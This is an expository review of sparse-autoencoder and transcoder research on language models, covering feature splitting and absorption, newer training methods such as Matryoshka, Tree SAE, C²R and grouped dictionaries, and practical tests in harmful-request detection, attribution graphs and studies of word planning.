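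The earlier synthetic data show why nesting discourages this. A general feature $p$ occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with a specific feature $c$ on another 5%. Suppose the smallest set has room only for the general latent:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the general latent alone | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |

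With separate latents, the general latent misses only $c$ on the 5% of inputs that contain both features. Absorption makes it inactive on those inputs, so the smallest set misses both features. Absorption still reduces the average number of active latents per input by 0.05, but it now adds 0.05 to the error. If the loss penalizes the number of active latents, absorption lowers the loss only when the penalty per active latent is greater than 1, which is also the most that the error can fall from reconstructing either feature alone.

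Nesting also introduces a smaller distortion. The general latent can lower its own error by adding a little of $c$ to its direction. If it writes $p + sc$ whenever $p$ is present, the two errors add up to

$$0.20\,s^2 + 0.05\,(1-s)^2 + 0.20\,s^2$$

The first two terms are the smallest set's error, and the last is the full dictionary's error on inputs with $p$ alone. The sum is lowest at $s = 1/9$, where it is 0.044 instead of 0.050. Correlated features mix here because the smallest set has too few latents, and the same mixing occurs when L0 is too low. In the Matryoshka paper's synthetic test, the parents' latents kept firing when their children were present, and the directions were nearly right but had small overlaps. An ordinary autoencoder with the same number of latents showed clear absorption.

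Google has since combined Matryoshka training with JumpReLU in Gemma Scope 2, a large set of dictionaries for Gemma 3 released publicly in December 2025.

### Specific latents that need a parent

A Matryoshka dictionary orders its latents from general to specific but doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build that link into the encoder. They arrange the latents in layers, assign each lower latent a parent, and let it fire only when the parent does:

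$$f_i^*(x) = f_i(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{f^*_{\text{parent}(i)}(x) > 0\}$$

This rules out complete absorption between a parent and its assigned child. But a parent could satisfy the rule by firing so weakly that it contributes nothing to the reconstruction. The loss therefore also requires the parents to reconstruct the input on their own, and then together with the children, much as in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Cao and colleagues' analysis also shows the distortion described above. On the child's inputs alone, this loss is lowest when the parent's direction is the same as the child's concept, and only the parent's other inputs prevent this.

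A fixed tree would leave many children under parents that rarely fire. The researchers therefore move dead children during training to parents that have accumulated a large error, either because they fire often or because they reconstruct poorly.

Cao and colleagues compared two- and four-layer trees with Matryoshka and TopK autoencoders on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, using about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. Trees and Matryoshka dictionaries did about equally well on absorption and splitting, and both beat TopK. The trees reconstructed better than either, but their decoder directions overlapped slightly more than those of the Matryoshka dictionaries. The paper lists a high number of dead latents as the main limitation, although moving the children left almost none in one four-layer run.

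The largest gain was in finding parent-child pairs. Researchers usually look for these by checking whether one latent fires whenever another does, but Cao and colleagues show that this check can produce false pairs. One dense latent, active on about 20% of tokens and close to the first principal component, is wrongly counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. Another latent, for words about time, also fires weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it is mistaken for the parent of a latent for political parties.

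In their stricter test, the researchers train a linear probe to detect the child's concept. They count a parent-child pair only if both features' decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary most similar to the probe. Trees produced many more qualifying pairs than the other dictionaries. However, the researchers designed the tree's loss to produce this kind of alignment, so the result shows that training worked as intended but not that GPT-2 organises its features in the same tree.

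*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces a related autoencoder that uses matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. Cao and colleagues report that it recovered a synthetic hierarchy that ordinary and Matryoshka autoencoders could not fully recover. In their GPT-2 comparison, it had the best reconstruction, but it did worse than plain TopK on absorption and splitting, and its latents were the least interpretable.

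### Consistent latents across inputs

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute both splitting and absorption to penalties computed separately on each input. Suppose a concept occurs at strength 1 on 100 inputs. One latent could cover them all, or two latents with the same direction could cover 50 each. In both cases, each input has one active latent and the L1 norms add up to 100, so neither an L0 nor an L1 penalty discourages the split.

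Their alternative takes the square root of the sum of each latent's squared activations over a whole batch, then penalises the total across latents. The single latent gives √100 = 10 and the two latents give √50 + √50, or about 14.1, so the penalty favours the single latent.

Applied to every pair, the penalty would also push unrelated latents to merge. C²R therefore compares each latent $i$ only with the latent $j$ whose decoder direction is most similar, and weights the result by the square of that similarity:

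$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_{ij}^2\,\bigl(\lVert z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert z_j\rVert_2\bigr)$$

Here $m$ is the width, $z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations over the batch, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative.

This weight turns out to matter as much as the batch sums. In a batch of 100 inputs from the parent-child example, 20 contain $p$ alone and five contain both features. The possible solutions compare as follows:

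| | Separate latents | One-third absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of L1 norms | 30.0 | 28.6 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two batch norms | 7.24 | 7.07 | 7.63 |
| Squared similarity of the directions | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The batch norms are highest for full absorption, but they are lower for partial absorption than for the correct solution. The correct solution has the lowest penalty only because of the weight, which sets the penalty to zero when the directions are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues' guarantee that the batch norms rise with absorption has the same limit, since it applies only when absorption exceeds a threshold. Of the absorption pairs they checked, 88.1% met this condition.

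They trained dictionaries with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 100 latents active per token, and averaged the results over five seeds. One baseline, OrtSAE, penalises similar decoder directions without using batch norms. The prediction score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged and 0 if it does no better than setting the activations to zero.

| Method | Absorption | Similarity to nearest latent | Latents per letter | Prediction score |
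|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 1.096 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 1.067 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 1.058 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 1.038 | 0.963 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds without making the model's predictions worse. According to the paper's text, C²R also had the lowest absorption, but Matryoshka's was about half that of C²R, with slightly worse predictions. Matryoshka also had the lowest absorption on Llama 3 8B. These results are useful independent evidence for Matryoshka training because they come from a group promoting a rival method.

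C²R's advantage over OrtSAE is less certain, since the confidence intervals for absorption overlap. The similarity column is weak evidence for either method because both losses penalise similarity directly. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, reducing the overlap between latents didn't make the latents more consistent across training runs.

The evidence on splitting is even weaker. The splitting score is the average number of latents representing each first letter. Across 26 letters, an average of 1.096 means about 28.5 latents and 1.038 means about 27, so the whole improvement comes from one or two letters. On Qwen3-8B, all four methods had the same splitting score, and BatchTopK's absorption was already below 1%.

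The paper's ablations, which remove parts of the method, give the clearest evidence that a lower absorption score can come with a worse dictionary:

| Version | Absorption | Similarity to nearest latent | Prediction score | Interpretability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full C²R | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.963 | 0.924 |
| Penalty on all pairs | 0.026 | 0.566 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| No similarity weight | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.844 | 0.987 |

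Both altered versions had less absorption than the full method, but their latents overlapped far more and their reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions more. The version that disturbed the predictions most also got the highest interpretability rating. Someone comparing these dictionaries only by absorption and ratings would prefer either altered version to the full one.

Strengthening the ordinary penalty has a similar effect. Doubling its weight lowered absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 but also lowered the prediction score from 0.963 to 0.952. Jin and colleagues chose the largest weight they tested that did not harm reconstruction. They also warn that the method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

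### Groups in place of single directions

If a feature fills a plane or a larger subspace, no arrangement of parents and children will make it a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi, who proved that such features can need exponentially many latents, propose an autoencoder whose units are small groups of directions. For each group $k$, an encoder block $E_k$ computes several numbers at once. The autoencoder keeps the $s$ groups whose numbers form the longest vectors and sets the others to zero. With $D_k$ for the group's decoder block and $\hat{x}$ for the sum of the active groups' outputs, the loss is

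$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_*$$

The second term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which discourages a group from using more dimensions than necessary. Nothing penalises the use of several coordinates within an active group, so training no longer rewards adding a new latent for each mixture of them.

However, the group's axes have no fixed meaning, because rotating all its coordinates together in the encoder and the decoder doesn't change the group's length, its output or the loss. The method is therefore a search for unique subspaces rather than unique directions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses one group that spans the feature's subspace. The proof doesn't cover inputs with several features.

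They tested the method on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small with 4,096 groups of six directions, of which 20 groups were active per token. The ordinary dictionaries had the same 24,576 directions and 120 active latents. For each measure, the table gives the best result among TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka:

| Measure | Groups | Best ordinary dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token performance retained | 98.7% | 99.7% |
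| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption, ten families of concepts | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Interpretability rating | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The families include weekdays, months and colours. For weekdays, identifying a member means using the unit that best detects weekdays to predict which weekday a text mentions. For this test, the researchers allowed ordinary dictionaries up to six latents, to match the six directions in a group, so the 17-point gain comes from a fair comparison.

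The absorption result for families is harder to interpret, because the researchers scored each group as one unit and each ordinary latent separately. A group of six directions can cover a whole family more easily than a single latent can. When they reduced the groups to two directions, absorption for families rose to 43.4%, close to the best ordinary dictionary. On first letters, where they scored every coordinate separately, the average rate rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, so group size doesn't explain the improvement on first letters.

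BatchTopK, not Matryoshka, was the best ordinary dictionary on first letters. This conflicts with Jin and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 2B, where Matryoshka had less than a fifth of BatchTopK's absorption, and with Cao and colleagues' results on another layer of GPT-2 Small. Which training method does better evidently depends on the layer and the settings, so one comparison isn't enough to rank them.

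Some groups combine features that an ordinary dictionary splits across latents. In Mistral-7B, eight groups respond to month names, and two of them account for 67% of the eight groups' activity on those names, compared with the earlier 28% for 12 ordinary latents. In prompts that called for a month, removing one group's subspace lowered the model's probability of naming one from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a control group changed that probability by less than two percentage points.

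The groups can be too large. One GPT-2 group covers days, months, years and seasons, which may explain the lower interpretability ratings. The nuclear norm only partly corrects this. On synthetic data, it reduced the number of dimensions used for a one-dimensional feature from 7.1 to 4.2, still about four times as many as needed.

### Agreement between seeds

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) aims to reduce instability and dead latents, whereas the methods above aim to reduce splitting and absorption. It reports that in many public dictionaries, the dot product of a latent's encoder row and decoder direction tends to be close to either 1 or 0. Latents near 1 were more likely to have a counterpart in a larger dictionary (correlation 0.65) and tended to have higher interpretability ratings (correlation 0.32).

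Their method fixes the product at exactly 1 for every latent. Training adjusts a free vector $a_i$, and the encoder row is

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction. For example, if $a_i = (0.5, 2)$ and $d_i = (1, 0)$, the encoder row becomes (1, 2), whose product with $d_i$ is 1. If the input is exactly the latent's own direction, the latent therefore gets a score of 1 before the constant term. The encoder can still differ from the decoder in every other dimension, so it can correct for interference from other latents.

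On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned ReLU dictionaries reconstructed better than standard ones at the same L0. With 4,096 latents, alignment reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to almost none. Fully tying the encoder and decoder also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

Brzozowski and Chung measured agreement by comparing each decoder direction with its nearest neighbour in a second run. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and 20 active per token, aligned TopK dictionaries agreed more across runs than standard ones throughout training. Some of this gain may come from having fewer dead latents, since a latent that never fires is unlikely to match anything in another run. The constraint also doesn't favour any one of several equally good sets of axes. Rotating an encoder row and its decoder direction together leaves their product unchanged, so both runs in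 the earlier circle example would remain equally good. The experiments don't measure absorption, which could persist in dictionaries that agree.

Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced for vision models in 2025, take a different approach to stability. They build each decoder direction as a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the activation data:

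$$D = WC$$

The rows of $C$ are the reference points, and each row of $W$ contains nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Fel and colleagues reported much more stable dictionaries and attributed the improvement to this constraint.

Brzozowski and Chung argue in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) that the stability came from the starting point instead. Every run used the same cluster centres and started with $W$ equal to the identity matrix, so all runs began training with the same decoder. The encoders and the data order varied, but the comparison covered only decoders. The ordinary autoencoders in the comparison started from different random decoders.

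They repeated the comparison on layer 6 of Pythia 160M, measuring the distance between nearest neighbours as one minus their cosine similarity. Archetypal runs with the shared start stayed at a distance of about zero throughout training. Archetypal runs with random starts ended at about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK runs ended at about 0.17. In this test the constraint made independent runs agree less, though the test used only one language model and the method was designed for vision.

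Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosine similarity can be misleadingly high because it compares angles from the origin, and activations often have a large shared average. For instance, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding a third coordinate of 3 to both gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), which have a similarity of 0.9. For the Pythia cluster centres, the average similarity was 0.36 before subtracting the mean activation and 0.002 afterwards. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a step that would remove this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find that step in the public code.

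A shared starting point can still be useful because it lets researchers carry labels from one dictionary to the next. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) took such a starting point from a public Matryoshka dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the latents in its smallest nested set by influence on next-token loss, measured as each latent's activation times the gradient along its direction, and kept just enough of the top latents to account for 90% of the total influence. They then copied only those latents' encoder rows into a new dictionary, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch.

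After seven such cycles, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two. Martin-Linares and Ling report that dictionaries built around this core scored better than Matryoshka baselines on several SAEBench metrics. But these latents weren't learned independently in the last run, because their encoder rows were carried over from the run before. The experiment is evidence that the same encoder rows remain useful when the decoder and the other latents are reinitialized. Repeating the procedure from several unrelated dictionaries would test whether the model's activations determine the core.

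## Results from practical use: detection tasks and circuit graphs

A dictionary that changes with its width and seed may still be useful. Researchers have tested this mainly by using latents to detect a property of a prompt and to trace how a model reached an output.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues, who devised the penalty on dense latents, wanted a test that didn't require knowing a model's true features, so they chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. A prompt counts as harmful if the user wants help with something harmful, whether or not the model complies.

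The standard tool for this is a linear probe, like the ones in the first-letter test. It can use everything in the activation vector, including accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. Smith and colleagues expected a probe limited to a few latents to pick up fewer of these differences and so do better on new kinds of prompts.

They took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse) to some harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contains. This gave 4,046 training and 1,014 validation examples. They used a further 3,850 examples to test how well a probe generalises out of distribution, meaning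 to data unlike its training data. These examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the request in capitals.

Linear probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B detected harmful prompts nearly perfectly. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training set and did well on the validation set, but they did worse than the linear probes out of distribution, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

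The public dictionaries had not been trained on real chatbot conversations, so the researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the dictionaries' reconstructions instead of the original vectors. With the original dictionary, these probes did 0.002 worse on the validation set and 0.048 worse out of distribution. The reconstruction therefore leaves out some information that matters mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

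Smith and colleagues suggest four possible causes and suspect a mixture of them:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.
- The latents may represent the relevant concepts unreliably.
- The dictionary may lack some of those concepts altogether.
- Latents may represent the accidental patterns just as well as the real ones.

Absorption could produce the same pattern of results. Suppose a general latent for danger writes the direction $p$, and a latent for poison has absorbed it and writes $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, where $c$ is specific to poison and perpendicular to $p$. If no training prompt mentions poison, a probe that uses only the danger latent will do well in training. But on a prompt with the vector $p + c$, only the poison latent fires, so this probe scores 0. A linear probe along $p$ scores $p \cdot (p + c) = 1$, the same as on any other dangerous prompt. Smith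 and colleagues list absorption among the method's known flaws but didn't test whether it explains the gap.

The latents did help find mistakes in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before comparing the probes, so the linear probes also benefited from what the latents had revealed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues, whom they cite, found such mistakes without a dictionary, by looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe.

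After this project, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because of other groups' disappointing results and flaws such as absorption and low sensitivity. The researchers still recommend the method for exploring behaviour that nobody can explain, but they speculate that the field has invested too much in it. Anthropic researchers did find a slight advantage for latents in detecting biology-related misuse when they took each latent's highest activation across the prompt. The same step helped only a little in detecting harmful intent.

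### Whether probing tests the dictionary

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, not whether a dictionary is clean or complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse probes an advantage. If harmful intent depends on a hundred concepts, a probe limited to 20 latents has to leave most of them out, however well each latent represents its concept. This hypothesis could fail for any interpretable set of units, so a negative result is evidence against interpretability as a whole more than against sparse autoencoders.

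A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still mattered. Slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the dictionary lacked the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the dictionary is poor. They added that the probing result was only one reason for the change of priorities, and that successful applications had been rare and often contrived.

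Marks's argument weakens the case that poor detection means the dictionaries use the wrong units. It doesn't make them more useful for detection, and the results of probes on reconstructions are harder to explain his way. Those probes could use every direction in the reconstructed vector, not just a few concepts, but still did worse than probes on the original vector. That loss comes from the dictionary, but it reflects missing information rather than how the dictionary divides up the information it keeps.

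Marks thinks a fairer experiment is to have people read the latents and choose which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had earlier done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed latents related to gender without needing examples labelled by gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

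### Finding unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for the poor results, based on the kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher names a concept first and then acts on it, whereas in discovery the researcher starts with a question and looks for the concept that answers it. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. The answer could be "surprise", a familiar concept, but one the researcher couldn't have specified in advance.

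Peng, Movva and colleagues distinguish between using latents to discover unknown concepts and using them to act on known ones, and they show that this distinction separates many of the positive results from the negative ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers trained on latents had no advantage over those trained on the original activations of Gemma 2 9B, even when labels were scarce or unreliable. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than latents did, and both prompting and fine-tuning were better at steering the model to write about them. Peng, Movva and colleagues note that a reconstruction contains less information than the original vector, which puts latents at a disadvantage in detection. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because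 developers train models to follow instructions.

As examples of discovery, they cite work that used latents to find what predicts clicks on headlines or partisanship in speeches to Congress, and Anthropic's circuit studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They don't claim that latents are useless for known concepts, and they mention some recent successes.

The distinction explains why failures in detection needn't carry over to discovery, but showing that latents are the best tool for discovery would require comparing them with other ways of generating hypotheses. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one participant noted that it was still unclear whether latents are better than methods that don't need access to a model's activations. Marks mentioned an exercise in which investigators had to find out what was wrong with a model, and searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to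 using latents.

Researchers can still use dictionaries that differ between runs to discover concepts, because they can test each suggested concept on new data without the dictionary. But a single run may miss a concept that another would have found, since many of the latents that Paulo and Belrose couldn't match across seeds were interpretable.

Splitting causes a less obvious problem, since it makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose a concept is present in 20% of headlines and raises clicks by the same small amount each time. If several latents divide those headlines among them, each has a weaker correlation with clicks than a single latent would:

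| Share of the concept's headlines that one latent covers | Correlation, relative to a single latent for the concept | Headlines needed for the same statistical power |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1 time |
| Half | 0.67 | 2.25 times |
| A tenth | 0.29 | About 12 times |

A very wide dictionary can represent a concept fully but split it across so many latents that none reaches statistical significance on its own. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a narrower dictionary or by testing groups of related latents together.

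### Split and missing steps in a circuit

In an attribution graph, splitting makes one step of the computation appear as many nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found a clear example with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A general latent for saying "during" would fire on all twelve, but no latent did. The latents also became more specific as the transcoder got wider.

Pruning a graph can also remove part of a step that is split across several latents. Suppose researchers keep the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence. One step accounts for 30% of the influence, and 14 other latents account for 5% each. If a single latent represents the step, it ranks first and survives. If 30 latents share the step equally, each accounts for only 1%. The 14 other latents rank above them and add up to 70%, so only ten of the 30 survive, and the graph shows a third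 of the step's influence.

Absorption can leave a circuit graph without a node that the researcher expects to see. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". On a prompt about New York, the graph would show a New York latent where prompts about most other cities show the general city latent, and someone comparing the graphs could wrongly conclude that the model uses two different mechanisms.

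The total effect on later latents can still be right. In the poison example, a later latent that reads the direction $p$ receives $1 \times (p \cdot p) = 1$ from the general latent. From the absorbing latent it receives

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{(p + c)\cdot p}{\sqrt{2}} = 1$$

Absorption doesn't change the size of the influence, but the influence comes from a node with a different label. This affects how a researcher explains the graph more than it affects the graph's arithmetic.

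### Grouping latents by hand

Ameisen and colleagues work around splitting by combining latents into larger units called supernodes. In the graph for the acronym "NDAG", three latents respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three latents influence the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one.

Depending on the prompt, the researchers group latents that fire in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar connections. They tried to automate this by clustering decoder directions or connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. For a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one group, or supernode, combines latents for "Michael", for "Michael Jordan" and for other celebrities. It also includes polysemantic latents, one of which fires more strongly on "synergy"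 than on Jordan's name.

The researchers acknowledge that this grouping is subjective, takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism is general, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts. Narrower transcoders would split less but capture less of the model's computation. The researchers think a hierarchical dictionary with both general and specific latents would be a better solution, and they mention Matryoshka autoencoders as a possible step towards one.

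Interventions supported several of the grouped graphs. On the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other group, as expected from the graph's two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the latents for the 6 in 36 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, changing the last digit but not the estimated size. Reversing the latents for the 9 in 59 gave 91.

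These results support the claim that the model computes the two parts separately, but they say little about whether the individual latents are the right units. When the researchers reverse every activation in a group $G$, they change what the group writes at a given layer by

$$\Delta = -2\sum_{i \in G} a_i\,d_i$$

where $a_i$ is a latent's activation and $d_i$ is its decoder direction for that layer. The model's response depends only on this sum. If a second transcoder divided the same sum among different latents, the intervention would have exactly the same effect on the model's output.

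Some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions is also built in. Ameisen and colleagues explain that with attention held fixed, suppressing one latent almost has to affect the latents that read from it directly, as the graph predicts. The real test is whether the effect reaches later latents and the output. They also adjusted the strength of their interventions by trial and error. In the acronym graph, reversing the "say _A" group, which has one latent compared with six in the "say D_" group, had little effect until they made the change stronger.

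Addition also gave them a way to check their labels, because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each latent fires. The labels they had based on ordinary text alone contained numerous mistakes. For instance, they had mislabelled a latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for sums that end in 5. They expect labels to be less accurate for vaguer subjects, such as the model's reasons for refusing a request.

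### Selecting latents by rule

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoder circuits to study whether models plan words in advance. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose "an" over "a" based on a word it hasn't written yet. They count this as planning only if an internal representation of "accountant" causes the model both to write that word later and to prepare for it by choosing "an".

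The experiments covered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and used public transcoders with 163,840 latents per layer. The test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for the article "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the 105 cases.

The researchers first read some of the graphs and grouped latents by hand, much as Ameisen and colleagues had done. They then replaced this judgment with a rule that they could apply to every example. A latent counts as a planning latent if it is active on the last word of the prompt and meets at least one of two conditions:

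- It promotes the planned word or the beginning of that word.
- The planned word appears in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most strongly.

The rule found latents similar to those the researchers had found by hand. It also let them check the groups on the whole dataset, although they had to know the planned word in advance.

When a model had answered correctly, they set its planning latents to zero, and its probability of choosing "an" fell. When it had answered wrongly, they multiplied the latents' activations by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which is more common and probably the model's default. As a control, they changed the same number of randomly chosen active latents. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but boosting them didn't help. The random latents probably had less influence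 on the output to begin with, so matching them by influence would have been a stricter control.

Most of the planning latents' influence passes through other latents, which the graphs show to be latents for saying "a" or "an". To test whether the accountant latents might instead promote "an" directly, because their decoder directions happen to resemble the direction for that word, the researchers repeated the interventions with all other latents held at their original values. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning latents did harm as often as it helped.

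Rhyming couplets needed a different rule, because the transcoders had no single latent for a rhyme such as "-ayed". Separate latents represented the vowel and the final consonant, often across several spellings. The researchers looked for latents whose top tokens are short and varied but mostly share a first vowel or last consonant. They report that they selected few irrelevant latents this way but missed many relevant ones. Replacing one rhyme's latents with another's made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any more likely, so the models seemed to choose a rhyme in advance without adapting the earlier words to it.

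Positive results like these don't require a unique transcoder. If the same rule selected different latents from another training run, and changing those had the same effect, the conclusion would still hold. Negative results depend much more on the dictionary. In sentences where the model has to choose between "is" and "are", Hanna and Ameisen often found latents for the number 1, less often for 2 and 3, and few for higher numbers. They can't tell whether the model lacks these representations or the transcoders missed them. They also found few planning latents when the models had to choose between "el" and "la" in Spanish. They attribute this mainly to the models' weaker Spanish, but the transcoders may also have missed representations here.

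The study fits only partly into the distinction between known and unknown concepts. Hanna and Ameisen knew which words to look for, but they found the intermediate latents for "a" and "an" through the graphs. They say that linear probes could also test for planning, but that researchers would have to train new probes for each task and would lose the detail of the graph.

### Uses that need a unique basis

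A participant in the discussion with Marks compared sparse autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which sort data into useful groups without claiming that these are the only correct ones. Marks largely agreed and said that he had always treated latents this way. For many purposes, a dictionary has to be readable or complete but doesn't have to be unique:

| Use | What the dictionary has to provide |
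|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses to test separately | Some readable latents close to the right concept |
| Explaining one output with groups of latents | Readable groups and small errors on that prompt |
| Detecting a concept | Latents that together fire on nearly all its cases |
| Removing a concept without labelled examples | Latents that together cover the concept and little else |
| Showing that a model doesn't represent a concept | A complete dictionary |
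| Counting a model's features | A unique dictionary at a justified level of detail |

Marks sees the most value in removing concepts without labelled examples, because researchers may sometimes be unable to collect data that separates a model's unwanted reasoning from the rest. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it expects a person to believe, and the two might always match in the available data. Another participant doubted that this would happen often if researchers put enough effort into collecting data.

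Absorption is a bigger problem than non-uniqueness when researchers try to remove a concept by removing its latents. If a latent for "actress" has absorbed part of the gender direction, removing the general gender latent leaves that part in place. The researcher has to find every latent that carries gender, but it doesn't matter whether another dictionary would divide gender differently.

Non-uniqueness is a more serious problem for what Marks calls "enumerative safety", the hope of examining everything a model represents and confirming that none of it is dangerous. A researcher could read every latent in one dictionary and find none about deception, even though the dictionary from a second training run contains one. Combining dictionaries from several runs would help, but researchers would still need evidence that the combined set leaves nothing out. Marks doubts that exhaustive interpretability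 is worth much more than approximate interpretability, so he has less reason to worry about this.

Even a complete dictionary can divide the same content into any number of latents, so we can't determine how many features a model has by counting latents. For example, the wider dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had more San Francisco latents than the narrower ones.
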